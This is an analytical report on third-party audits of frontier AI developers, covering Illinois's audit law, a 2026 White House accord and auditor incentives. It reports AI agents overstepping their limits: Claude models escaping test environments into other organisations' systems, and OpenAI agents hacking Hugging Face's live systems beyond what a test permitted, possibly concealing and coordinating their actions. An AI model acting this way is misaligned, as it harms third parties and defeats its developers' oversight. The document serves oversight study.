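Auditors of the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, can check whether the developer keeps the promises in its own safety framework, much as the Northeastern team checked pymetrics against the company's own standard of fairness. New York City could tell auditors of hiring software what to calculate because the four-fifths rule already existed, but nobody has an equally settled formula for deciding whether an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon.

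Twelve companies had published a safety framework by May 2025. That month, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposed ways for outsiders to check whether companies follow their frameworks. The paper distinguishes this check, called a compliance review, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks. For example, a developer that promises to test every model for biological danger with a ten-question quiz complies if it gives every model the quiz, even if the quiz reveals little about the danger.

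### The case for checking only the promises

A written promise gives the auditor a criterion that the developer can hardly dispute. For example, if a developer promised to finish its tests for hacking skills before each release, but released a model on March 3 and finished the tests on March 10, it broke the promise, and a second auditor with the same records would agree. It is harder to show that the developer did too little about hacking, because the auditor would first have to establish how much is enough, and the developer's experts would probably know more about that than the auditor.

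Narrow audits also make sense while the science of AI assessment is immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and says there is little agreement about the key risks. A legislature that prescribed a test today might be stuck with it long after researchers had found it worthless. A developer can replace the test when it next revises its framework, and the auditor then checks the new commitment. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly defends mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

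An auditor who investigates fewer questions needs less confidential information from the developer. A frontier developer's secrets include its model weights, which a thief could copy and run. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A narrow scope reduces this risk but does not remove it, because an auditor can learn something damaging even in a compliance review. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data.

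Narrowing an audit saves money, but halving the number of questions would not halve the cost. Reviewers' fees rise with the hours they work, but Homewood and colleagues point out that some costs stay the same whatever the scope and may put a review out of reach for smaller companies. For example, managers have to negotiate terms, and lawyers have to supervise what the reviewer sees.

Homewood and colleagues also expect reviews to make companies keep more of their promises. Their evidence comes from other fields, where employees perform better when they expect an audit and sometimes tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior management. Other employees stay silent because they fear retaliation, or because a record that their employer knew about a danger could help someone sue the company.

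### Three sizes of review

Homewood and colleagues divide a review into six choices and offer a "minimalist", a "more ambitious" and a "comprehensive" option for each. The table shows three of the choices and the trade-off they identify in each.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm as subcontractor | A Big Four firm with several kinds of specialist | Range of expertise against expense |
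| Access | High-level records, such as organisation charts and board minutes | The same, plus records of procedures and interviews with staff | All of these, plus daily operations and technical evidence such as system logs and tests of the models | Confidence in the findings against the security of information |
| Report | The company announces that a review took place | The company publishes the overall result and shares a summary privately with customers, industry bodies and governments | The company publishes the summary and shares detailed results privately | Assurance for outsiders against the security of information |

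The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) appear in every column because they have long experience of compliance work and of keeping clients' secrets, although they know little about frontier AI. This experience does not guarantee a good audit, as the study of PwC's factory monitoring showed. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models for dangerous abilities, know frontier AI better but have less experience of this kind, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of firm.

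The choices depend on one another. Hiring an AI specialist adds little if the reviewer will see only organisation charts and board minutes. Those records can show that a safety committee exists and met in June, but not whether engineers did what the committee decided.

The other three choices are how the reviewer turns promises into tests, whether a bad result delays any release, and how often reviews take place. A company that took the minimalist option on every choice would decide when to be reviewed, show high-level records to an accounting firm, continue its releases whatever the outcome, and announce that a review had happened. Outsiders would learn almost nothing from the announcement. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge the main weaknesses, including the risk that a company waits until it expects a good result, but still consider both the minimalist and the more ambitious options realistic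 for a leading developer's first review.

Many promises must be made more specific before anyone can test them. Homewood and colleagues imagine a company that promises to keep its safety case accurate after it releases a model. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable.) The company, or a firm it hires, lists "controls" meant to achieve this, such as appointing two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of the controls. This produces specific findings, but the company sets the scope twice, once when it writes the promise and again when it decides what counts as keeping it. The company could also pass the test for every control and still have an inaccurate safety case.

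### When developers want outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose member firms are themselves frontier developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published in August of that year, describes how its members use outsiders. It lists three purposes:

- confirmation: the outsider checks how the developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions
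- robustness: the outsider examines the developer's safety claims with methods of the outsider's own choosing
- supplementation: the outsider provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's framework requires extra safeguards. The Forum considers outside assessment most valuable when a model is near or past such a threshold, when the developer is relying on a new kind of safeguard, or when a test requires highly specialised or classified knowledge. For a model far from any threshold, the Forum suggests targeted confirmation may be enough.

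This is a sensible way to use scarce auditors, since the Forum reports that few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely. But a developer usually learns how far a model is from a threshold by running its own tests. If those tests understate the model's abilities, the developer will ask for only light scrutiny of a model that needs the most. The Forum's members also have an obvious interest in letting developers decide when to call in an outsider and how deeply the outsider may look.

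However, the Forum's account of confirmation also includes a "methodology review", which is more demanding than a compliance review. The assessor asks whether a test of biological knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of general microbiology. The developer with the ten-question quiz would pass a compliance review but fail a methodology review. Confirmation can also involve repeating the developer's tests, which the Forum says often exposes subtle but important faults, such as errors in running a test or hidden biases in scoring the answers. An auditor can do all of this without choosing which risks matter, by accepting the developer's list and questioning how well the developer has tested each item on it.

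### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois became the first US state to require audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. The audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, so there are no findings to judge it by yet.

The duty falls on what the law calls large frontier developers. These companies have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later modifications as well as the original training. They and their affiliates must also have had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Neither condition measures danger directly. A company that trained an equally capable model with computing below the threshold would be exempt from the audit, as would a start-up with a dangerous model but too little revenue.

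Each year the company must hire a third party to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the law. That section requires the company to publish and follow a framework, review it yearly, publish a report with each new model, send summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Because the company must follow its framework, the audit also covers the promises the company made in it.

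Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the audit covers the Act's requirements in general, but the statute limits it to Section 10. Other sections require companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and forbid them to punish whistleblowers. An auditor who noticed a late incident report would not have to mention it unless the company had also broken a promise in its framework.

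The auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The report must also describe the audit's methods, the kind of information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published under the Act. The company may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The statute doesn't specify whether "materials" include the model itself, or who decides what is reasonably necessary, so an auditor who wanted to rerun a safety test might have to argue for access.

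The company chooses the auditor and pays the fee, but it may not make payment depend on the result. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The statute doesn't limit how many years the same firm may audit the same company, although familiarity made supplier inspectors more lenient. It also doesn't explicitly stop the auditor from selling the company other services, a practice that Homewood and colleagues regard as a source of overly favourable reviews.

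Developers may have few auditors to choose from. Latham & Watkins expect the requirements to shrink the pool considerably in the short term, because traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The market also has very few clients, so an auditor that loses one frontier developer could lose a large part of its income. This gives the auditor a reason to keep that developer happy even if no single payment depends on the result.

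Compared with the options Homewood and colleagues set out, Illinois's requirements for the timing and publication of audits are fairly ambitious. The consequences for the company's work are minimal, because a bad audit does not oblige the company to delay anything. However, if a company breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation.

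### Who sees the full report

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions itself and may remove whatever it needs to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

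The company receives the unredacted report and must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. Officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a copy redacted on the grounds listed above. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one.

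This could significantly affect enforcement. An auditor might find that a company promised to keep its model weights on isolated machines but left them on an ordinary office network. The company might redact that finding on cybersecurity grounds, perhaps properly, since publishing it could help thieves. But the Attorney General, the only official who can seek a penalty for the broken promise, would receive the same redacted copy as the public.

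In May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed a draft that would have entitled the state to see more of the auditor's findings. Under this draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), officials who asked for the report would have received it with only the redactions that federal law required. The auditor would have had to list any noncompliance it identified, whereas the final law requires only material deviations to be listed. Audits would have begun in 2027, a year earlier than under the final law. But the draft lacked the final law's rules on the auditor's competence, payment and financial interests, which make the auditor better qualified and more independent.

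### How much of the framework the law prescribes

A framework in Illinois must cover ten topics, and the company must describe how it "approaches" each one. The table shows what this leaves open for the most important topics.

| Topic | What the law fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Three kinds of catastrophe above a set scale of harm | Whether to cover anything else |
| Danger thresholds | The company must describe how it defines and assesses them | Where they lie and which tests to use |
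| Safeguards | It must describe how it applies them and reviews their adequacy before release | Which safeguards to use and how strong they should be |
| Outside assessors | It must describe how it uses them | Who they are, how often they come and what they see |
| Security of unreleased model weights | It must describe its practices | The level of protection |
| Internal use of models | It must describe how it manages the risks, including a model getting round oversight | What it does about them |
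| Revision | Yearly review, and publication of material changes with reasons within 30 days | What to change, including whether to weaken a promise |

The other required topics are recognised standards and best practices, safety incidents, and internal governance.

The law therefore sets the topics that the framework must cover, and the developer writes nearly all the specific commitments that an auditor could test. Even where the law uses the word "adequacy", the auditor only has to check that the company reviewed its safeguards in the way it described, and doesn't have to agree with the company's conclusion.

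Standards could change this balance over time. A company must describe how its framework incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. Standards for frontier models are still scarce, so companies have little to incorporate. If detailed ones appear, a company that ignores them will have to explain its approach in public, although the law still won't require it to adopt any particular standard.

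### An omitted risk and a vague promise

A hypothetical developer's framework covers only the law's three kinds of catastrophic risk. While reading internal messages, the auditor learns that the company's chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal users and that staff have known this for months.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Separate suicides don't fit this definition, however many there are. The framework may lawfully omit them, and the auditor can still report that the company has substantially complied.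 The statute neither forbids nor requires the auditor to comment on the chatbot, but confidentiality terms that the company may impose could discourage it.

If the framework had omitted the danger of a model evading its developer's control, the auditor could report the gap as a material deviation. The legal definition of catastrophic risk includes that danger, and the company must describe how it identifies capabilities that could pose such a risk. The company might fill the gap the following year with a paragraph too vague to violate.

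Homewood and colleagues give a real example of loose wording from Anthropic's 2025 framework, in which the company wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Suppose the invented developer copies this sentence and then consults nobody before releasing its riskiest model. The auditor cannot report a deviation, because "may" allows the developer to do nothing. The most useful thing the auditor could do is note, in the assessment of internal controls, that the company has no procedure for deciding when to ask an outsider.

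Other vague promises would leave the auditor unable to reach any conclusion. If a company promises "appropriate" security, for instance, the auditor might reasonably say that the promise isn't specific enough to test.

Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such wording with if-then commitments. The invented developer could promise that if a model reaches a given threshold, two outside experts will review the results before release. An auditor could then ask for the experts' names and the dates of the review and the release. Homewood and colleagues also suggest requiring reviewers to point out promises too vague to test. The Illinois law mentions recommendations only in connection with deviations, and a developer can't deviate from a promise that is impossible to break.

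### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use the same computing and revenue thresholds as Illinois. Both require a published framework, but neither requires an audit. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 others, California trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies powers to verify what the companies claim. So far the state relies much more on trust than on verification. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to learn that a company has broken its promises. Legislators in both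 states had considered audits. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that independent audits, due to start in 2030, were dropped from SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. New York's legislators removed their audit clause after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). *Trust but Verify* lists how detailed a framework should be among the choices California faces as it puts the law into practice, and that choice will largely determine how much an auditor could check.

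Federal rules may eventually replace state audit requirements. A developer can comply with the Illinois law by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if those rules also require independent audits. DLA Piper report that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a draft bill that would have the federal government license the organisations that audit frontier developers.

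### Whether a company can pass by promising little

Auditing developers against their own safety frameworks can reward those that promise less. Suppose one hypothetical developer, Alder, makes 40 precise promises and keeps 36, while another, Birch, makes five vague ones and keeps them all. Alder's audit report lists four deviations, if the auditor considers them all material. If a court treated these as four successive violations, Alder could owe up to $10 million in Illinois, which is $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others. Birch gets a clean report and owes nothing, although Alder may well be the safer company. Alder's lawyers would probably then advise it to promise less.

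Defenders of the law can answer that Birch has to publish its framework, so journalists, customers and competitors can compare its five promises with Alder's 40. Birch must also address all ten topics. Alder can't quietly shorten its list, because it has to publish any material change and justify it within 30 days. Birch also can't make up for a weak framework with strong advertising if that involves materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, which the law forbids.

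These rules should prevent companies from publishing a nearly blank framework. Doing so would probably break the law, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty for a document that lacks the required contents. But a framework that covers every required topic weakly can still be lawful, and only public embarrassment or the loss of customers would give the company a reason to improve it.

New York City relied on similar pressure, but most employers in the Cornell study posted no audit report. Publication is more likely to work in Illinois, which covers a small number of very large companies that journalists and researchers already follow closely. The state will also publish a list of the developers that have filed the required disclosures, so outsiders will at least know whose report is missing.

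The technology trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315, which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. The trade groups argued that an audit requirement was premature without certified auditors, established methods or accepted safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law requires only a "relatively modest" audit of whether a company complies with its own framework. This reply defends the audit's narrow scope well, because an auditor doesn't need an accepted safety standard to find out whether a company ran the tests it promised. It is weaker on the lack of certified auditors and established methods, which even a narrow audit needs.

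The Center also wants other states to set substantive standards for an adequate framework. Such standards would remove much of Birch's advantage, but legislators would have to settle the scientific disputes that the narrow audit was designed to avoid. A simpler change would be to require the auditor to list every promise that was too vague to test and any serious danger it noticed outside the framework. The auditor would not have to judge how safe the company was, because readers could do that themselves. Birch's report, for example, would list five promises as too vague to test.

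## Companies' promises in 2026 to admit outside auditors

Illinois will not require an audit of a frontier developer until 2028, but six companies have promised to hire outside auditors sooner. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump told federal agencies the same day to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

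The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

### Controls that operate "as intended"

The accord describes four layers of control. First, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the goals its developer wants) in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. Third, the company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone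 involved and makes sure the company acts on them. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text.

The words "as intended" largely determine what the auditor looks for, because the company decides what each control is intended to do. Suppose a developer builds a filter to stop its chatbot from helping people make nerve agents, and sets it to block 70% of dangerous requests because a stricter filter would also turn away too many chemistry students. The auditor sends 1,000 dangerous requests and the filter blocks 720. The control is operating as intended, although 280 dangerous requests got through. The auditor may think 70% is far too low, but the accord doesn't require an opinion on that. If the developer has no filter for some other danger, the auditor has no control to test for it.

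Mark Zuckerberg of Meta similarly says in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) that the companies want to give the public confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend". It is reasonable to want to know this about a product, but people outside the company may also want to know whether they would have intended the same thing.

The accord is stricter about hacking, where it requires a result and not just a procedure. Companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An auditor could put a model in a closed test environment, leave a security gap and see whether the model uses it to get out. If it does, the controls have failed, however well the company thinks they work. Mascellino connects this wording to incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. Anthropic, for example, had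 reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission.

The companies and the White House agreed on a short list of risks, and each company decides what to do about nearly all of them. The developer so indirectly sets most of the audit's scope, as it does in an audit against a safety framework. The accord doesn't even require the company to publish the controls that the auditor will test.

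### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what the White House published that evening:

- by December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls
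- by January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance

None of these dates is a deadline for finishing an audit. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on December 31 has met its deadline, even if the auditor doesn't start until the following summer.

The timing is also awkward, because the standards the auditor needs as a criterion are due a month after it is hired. A contract signed in December must either fix the audit's scope before the standards exist or leave it open. An open contract could lead to a broad audit if the auditor may decide what else to cover, but the company might reserve that decision for itself. The company might also ask the auditor to help write the standards, which would make good use of the auditor's expertise but leave it judging its own advice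 later.

The first board reviews will probably happen before any outside auditor reaches a conclusion. An auditor hired on December 31 would have one month to work before a committee meeting on January 31. The Northeastern University team needed about three months to check five claims about pymetrics' hiring software, which is much simpler than a frontier model. The committees will therefore have to rely mainly on what the companies' own staff tell them.

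It is also unclear how much auditing the companies have agreed to pay for. In September, the auditor was to assess whether controls work. In the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Read literally, that phrase could mean continuously testing the models themselves, whether or not the company has a relevant control. It may also be a loose summary written for social media. The contracts will settle what the auditor must do, but the companies have not had to agree to publish them.

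### What remains for each company to decide

| Question | What the accord and the December dates fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether controls operate as intended, with three example areas and a rule against unintended hacking | Other risks, how strong the controls must be, and which models to test first |
| Access | Nothing specific | Whether the auditor sees records, staff, logs or the model's internals |
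| Choice of auditor | The auditor must be external and independent | Who qualifies, and what counts as independent |
| Completion | A date for hiring | When the audit ends and how often it is repeated |
| Reporting | The board committee receives the auditor's reports | Whether the public or the government sees any of them |
| Consequences | The company's internal team and board committee see that problems are fixed | How quickly, and whether a release must wait |

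In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of vastly different rigour, because the accord doesn't define who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

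Some of the accord's omissions are defensible. A one-page text would probably have specified access to model internals badly, and six competitors might not have signed it. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But the first contracts are due before those standards, and the terms the companies accept this winter are likely to influence what they later consider normal.

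Companies can also admit outsiders on their own terms. In October, Aswad (2026) questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to allowing independent evaluations of its models would create meaningful oversight. The number of evaluators a company admits is a poor measure of oversight. Ten evaluators who each test a topic the company picked may learn less about its blind spots than one who can follow a clue into another department. An evaluator who depends on an invitation also has to consider whether the company will invite them back if they ask an unwelcome question.

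An outsider could get a wider view by working inside the company, an arrangement that the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) includes among current proposals for outside assessment. An assessor who works in the building for a year might hear that engineers had dropped a test because it kept failing, which no document request would have uncovered. The drawback is that familiarity made inspectors of suppliers more lenient, and an embedded assessor is at the same site every day. The company would also still decide which meetings and message channels the assessor could join, unless the terms prevented it.

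### How the choice of auditor narrows an audit

A company can narrow an audit without explicitly excluding anything, most simply by choosing a firm that is good at one thing. Accounting firms and firms that test models have different strengths, and Desai notes that neither kind is automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system. The accord allows "an auditor or evaluator", so a company that is confident in its paperwork but worried about its model can hire an auditor and no evaluator. It may also do this without intending to narrow the audit, because its finance department already knows an accounting firm.

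The budget also narrows an audit. If a company offers a fixed fee that covers 600 hours, the auditor will spend them on the questions everyone expects. If a strange result turns up in hour 590, the auditor will probably mention it briefly in the report but not investigate it.

The prospect of future work can influence an auditor more than this year's fee. Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor earns a profit of $500,000 a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for four more years, for $2 million in future profit. Halfway through the audit, one of its staff notices something odd in a part of the system that nobody asked about. Investigating it would cost $40,000 in staff time that the fee doesn't cover. The auditor also thinks that investigating would annoy the developer and raise the chance of losing the contract by ten percentage points.

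The auditor's expected cost of investigating further is then $40,000 + 0.10 × $2,000,000 = $240,000. Five-sixths of that comes from the risk of losing the client. This risk can deter the auditor even if the developer makes no threats and the contract lets the auditor look wherever it likes.

Competition between auditors adds to the pressure to narrow audits. If one firm offered to test twelve controls for $1 million and another offered to test four for $300,000, both audits would satisfy the accord, so a company that only wanted to keep its promise would have little reason to pay for the other eight. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary associated with the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

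Desai describes how a developer may dispute a serious security weakness that an evaluator finds, or push to narrow the finding's scope. The evaluator needs to be able to stand by the evidence, which is harder if the developer will decide whether to renew the contract. If the evaluator gives way, the board committee receives a milder account of the problem and has no reason to suspect that it was softened.

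### Pooled fees, assigned auditors and licences

Reformers have proposed several ways to loosen the developer's hold on its auditor. The invented case above helps to show what each would do.

Under pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund, which pays the auditors. If the fund covered extra hours when an auditor had good reason to investigate, the $40,000 would no longer be an obstacle. But if the developer still chose next year's auditor, the $200,000 in expected losses would remain. Someone would also have to run the fund, and one candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, the companies and the task force will now communicate through it. If the Forum controlled the fund, an auditor would depend on all the developers together instead of on one. That might be an improvement,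 since rivals have some interest in seeing each other's faults exposed, but they also share an interest in keeping audits short.

If a third party, such as a regulator, assigned the auditor, the developer could no longer drop a firm for asking too much, which would remove the $200,000. But few firms can audit a frontier model, and some of those may already work for one of the six companies or for a competitor. A regulator that excluded every firm with a connection might have no competent auditor left to assign. If it instead chose at random among all auditors, it might assign an accounting firm that lacks the expertise to test a model's knowledge of viruses.

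Under licensing, by contrast, the developer may still choose and pay the auditor. A licence sets a minimum standard of competence and gives the auditor something to lose. Suppose a firm would lose $5 million of business along with its licence, and thought there was a 2% chance that the licensing body would discover it had ignored a clue. The expected penalty for ignoring the clue would be $100,000, less than half the $240,000 cost of investigating it, so in this example a licence alone would not be enough to make the auditor investigate. If the chance of detection were 5%, the expected penalty would be $250,000, which is more than the cost of investigating. A licensing scheme therefore needs someone to re-examine a fair share of the audits, in addition to an entrance exam for auditors.

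Congress is discussing a version of this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft from June, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. The Center for Democracy and Technology uses the term "independent verification organizations" for outside assessors who could certify models against specific claims or requirements. Such certification can be rigorous, but its breadth depends on who writes the claims. If the developer writes them, a model could be accurately certified against only a few claims that the developer was sure it would meet.

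The same limit applies to the other reforms. Even if a regulator assigns the auditor, a fund pays it and the government licenses it, it will report only on the company's controls if it is instructed to check whether those controls work as intended. It would need a separate right to add questions. A simpler safeguard is to make the auditor state what it did not examine. Desai wants reports to state their scope and limitations clearly, and warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement when major risks lie outside the scope. HireVue's press release about its 2020 audit shows how easily this happens even when the auditor is careful.

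Much of this advice comes from firms that sell audits. Fortune, which published Desai's article, disclosed that Schellman provides the kind of assurance the article discusses. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), published by the Big Four accounting firm EY, encourages more active oversight, and EY would be an obvious candidate for some of the resulting work. These firms' recommendations for accreditation and minimum qualifications warrant the most scepticism, because established auditors already have them and newcomers don't. Desai acknowledges that expensive assurance could shut out small developers, but those are auditors' clients, not their rivals. The advice to publish what an audit excluded deserves more trust, because following it makes the auditor's own product look less impressive.

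Established firms are also changing what they offer. Desai cites a joint service from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the certifier AIUC. It combines quarterly technical tests of AI agents with SOC 2 examinations, in which accountants report on a company's controls over matters such as data security. This partly answers the objection that accountants can't test models, but it doesn't settle who decides what else to test.

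### The case for leaving the terms to the companies

The accord's opening gives one reason for leaving control with the developers, which is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is a fair reason to let a company design and run its own safeguards. It knows its models and must answer for accidents, and an outsider who dictated the controls would share the blame if they failed. But it doesn't follow that the company should also decide which questions an auditor may ask about those controls. Companies are responsible for their financial accounts too, and that doesn't entitle them to stop an auditor from examining the loans.

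Trump gave reporters another reason, saying it is "very hard" for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. This is a fair description, and it supports giving auditors more time, more expert staff and deeper access. It supports a short list of questions only if the budget can't grow, because each added question would then reduce the time for the others.

The best reason to leave auditors' methods open is that the science is immature, as the Center for Democracy and Technology also acknowledges, so fixing them now would be risky. Six companies that try different arrangements could learn which work, but only if someone can compare the results. To do that, outsiders would need to know at least what each auditor examined, how long it took and what it found, but the accord sends that information to six separate board committees.

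Critics of relying on audits want stronger measures. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks requires "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers, as Duball reports. A company that expected to be held liable for harms outside an audit's scope would have a reason to widen that scope, although its lawyers might worry about creating a written record of every danger it knew of.

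### The risk of auditing the wrong harms

The Center for Democracy and Technology worries that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on hiring software as one that fell short, saying the law appears to have been "scoped too narrowly to meaningfully change employer behavior".

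New York's law let employers decide that they needed no audit, which probably limited its effect more than the short list of measurements did. All six companies in the accord have agreed to be audited, so the accord's list of risks matters more.

That list names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These deserve attention because a single failure could hurt a great many people. But most people who use a chatbot are more likely to get bad medical advice, be rejected for a job by biased software or have a private conversation leak than to be harmed by one of these threats. The commitment covers "areas like cybersecurity", so a company may include these more common harms but doesn't have to.

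Anthropic's disclosures suggest that the omitted risks matter to the companies. Before selling shares to the public, it warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, and that it was unclear which laws applied to the harms they might cause. It gave this warning because securities law requires a company to describe the risks to its business. An auditor could cover all three areas named in the accord without examining how often those harms occur.

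Adding them would require a different kind of evidence. The Center notes that it is difficult to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system in different settings. A laboratory test can show whether a model will explain how to culture a virus, but to learn whether it makes lonely teenagers lonelier, an auditor would need records of real use, follow-up over months and probably the help of people who study teenagers. None of the six companies has to hire an auditor for that kind of study by December 31.

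## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task by issuing commands to a computer.) Hundreds of the agents took part in breaking into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although the test did not permit this.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate its agents: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes what the agents did and the terms on which OpenAI let them investigate. No law required OpenAI to invite them, and it invited them two months before it signed the White House accord on outside auditors.

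### Seven questions and two days

On July 29, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally, only test them or mean to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the main steps, in order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
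6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the design of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions closely resemble ones that METR had published the day before, in a post on how outsiders should investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The auditors therefore helped write the list, which gave them more say than an auditor has when the criterion is a developer's own safety framework.

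OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. It said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to an internal store of software packages that day, and July 13 because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts supported the end date, but the agreement did not let the investigators check whether a model had gained that access earlier. Nearly everything they read dated from July 7 or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the request as covering only July 7 to July 13.

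The team planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. METR's policy is to take no payment from a company for an independent assessment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data, and OpenAI supplied more several times.

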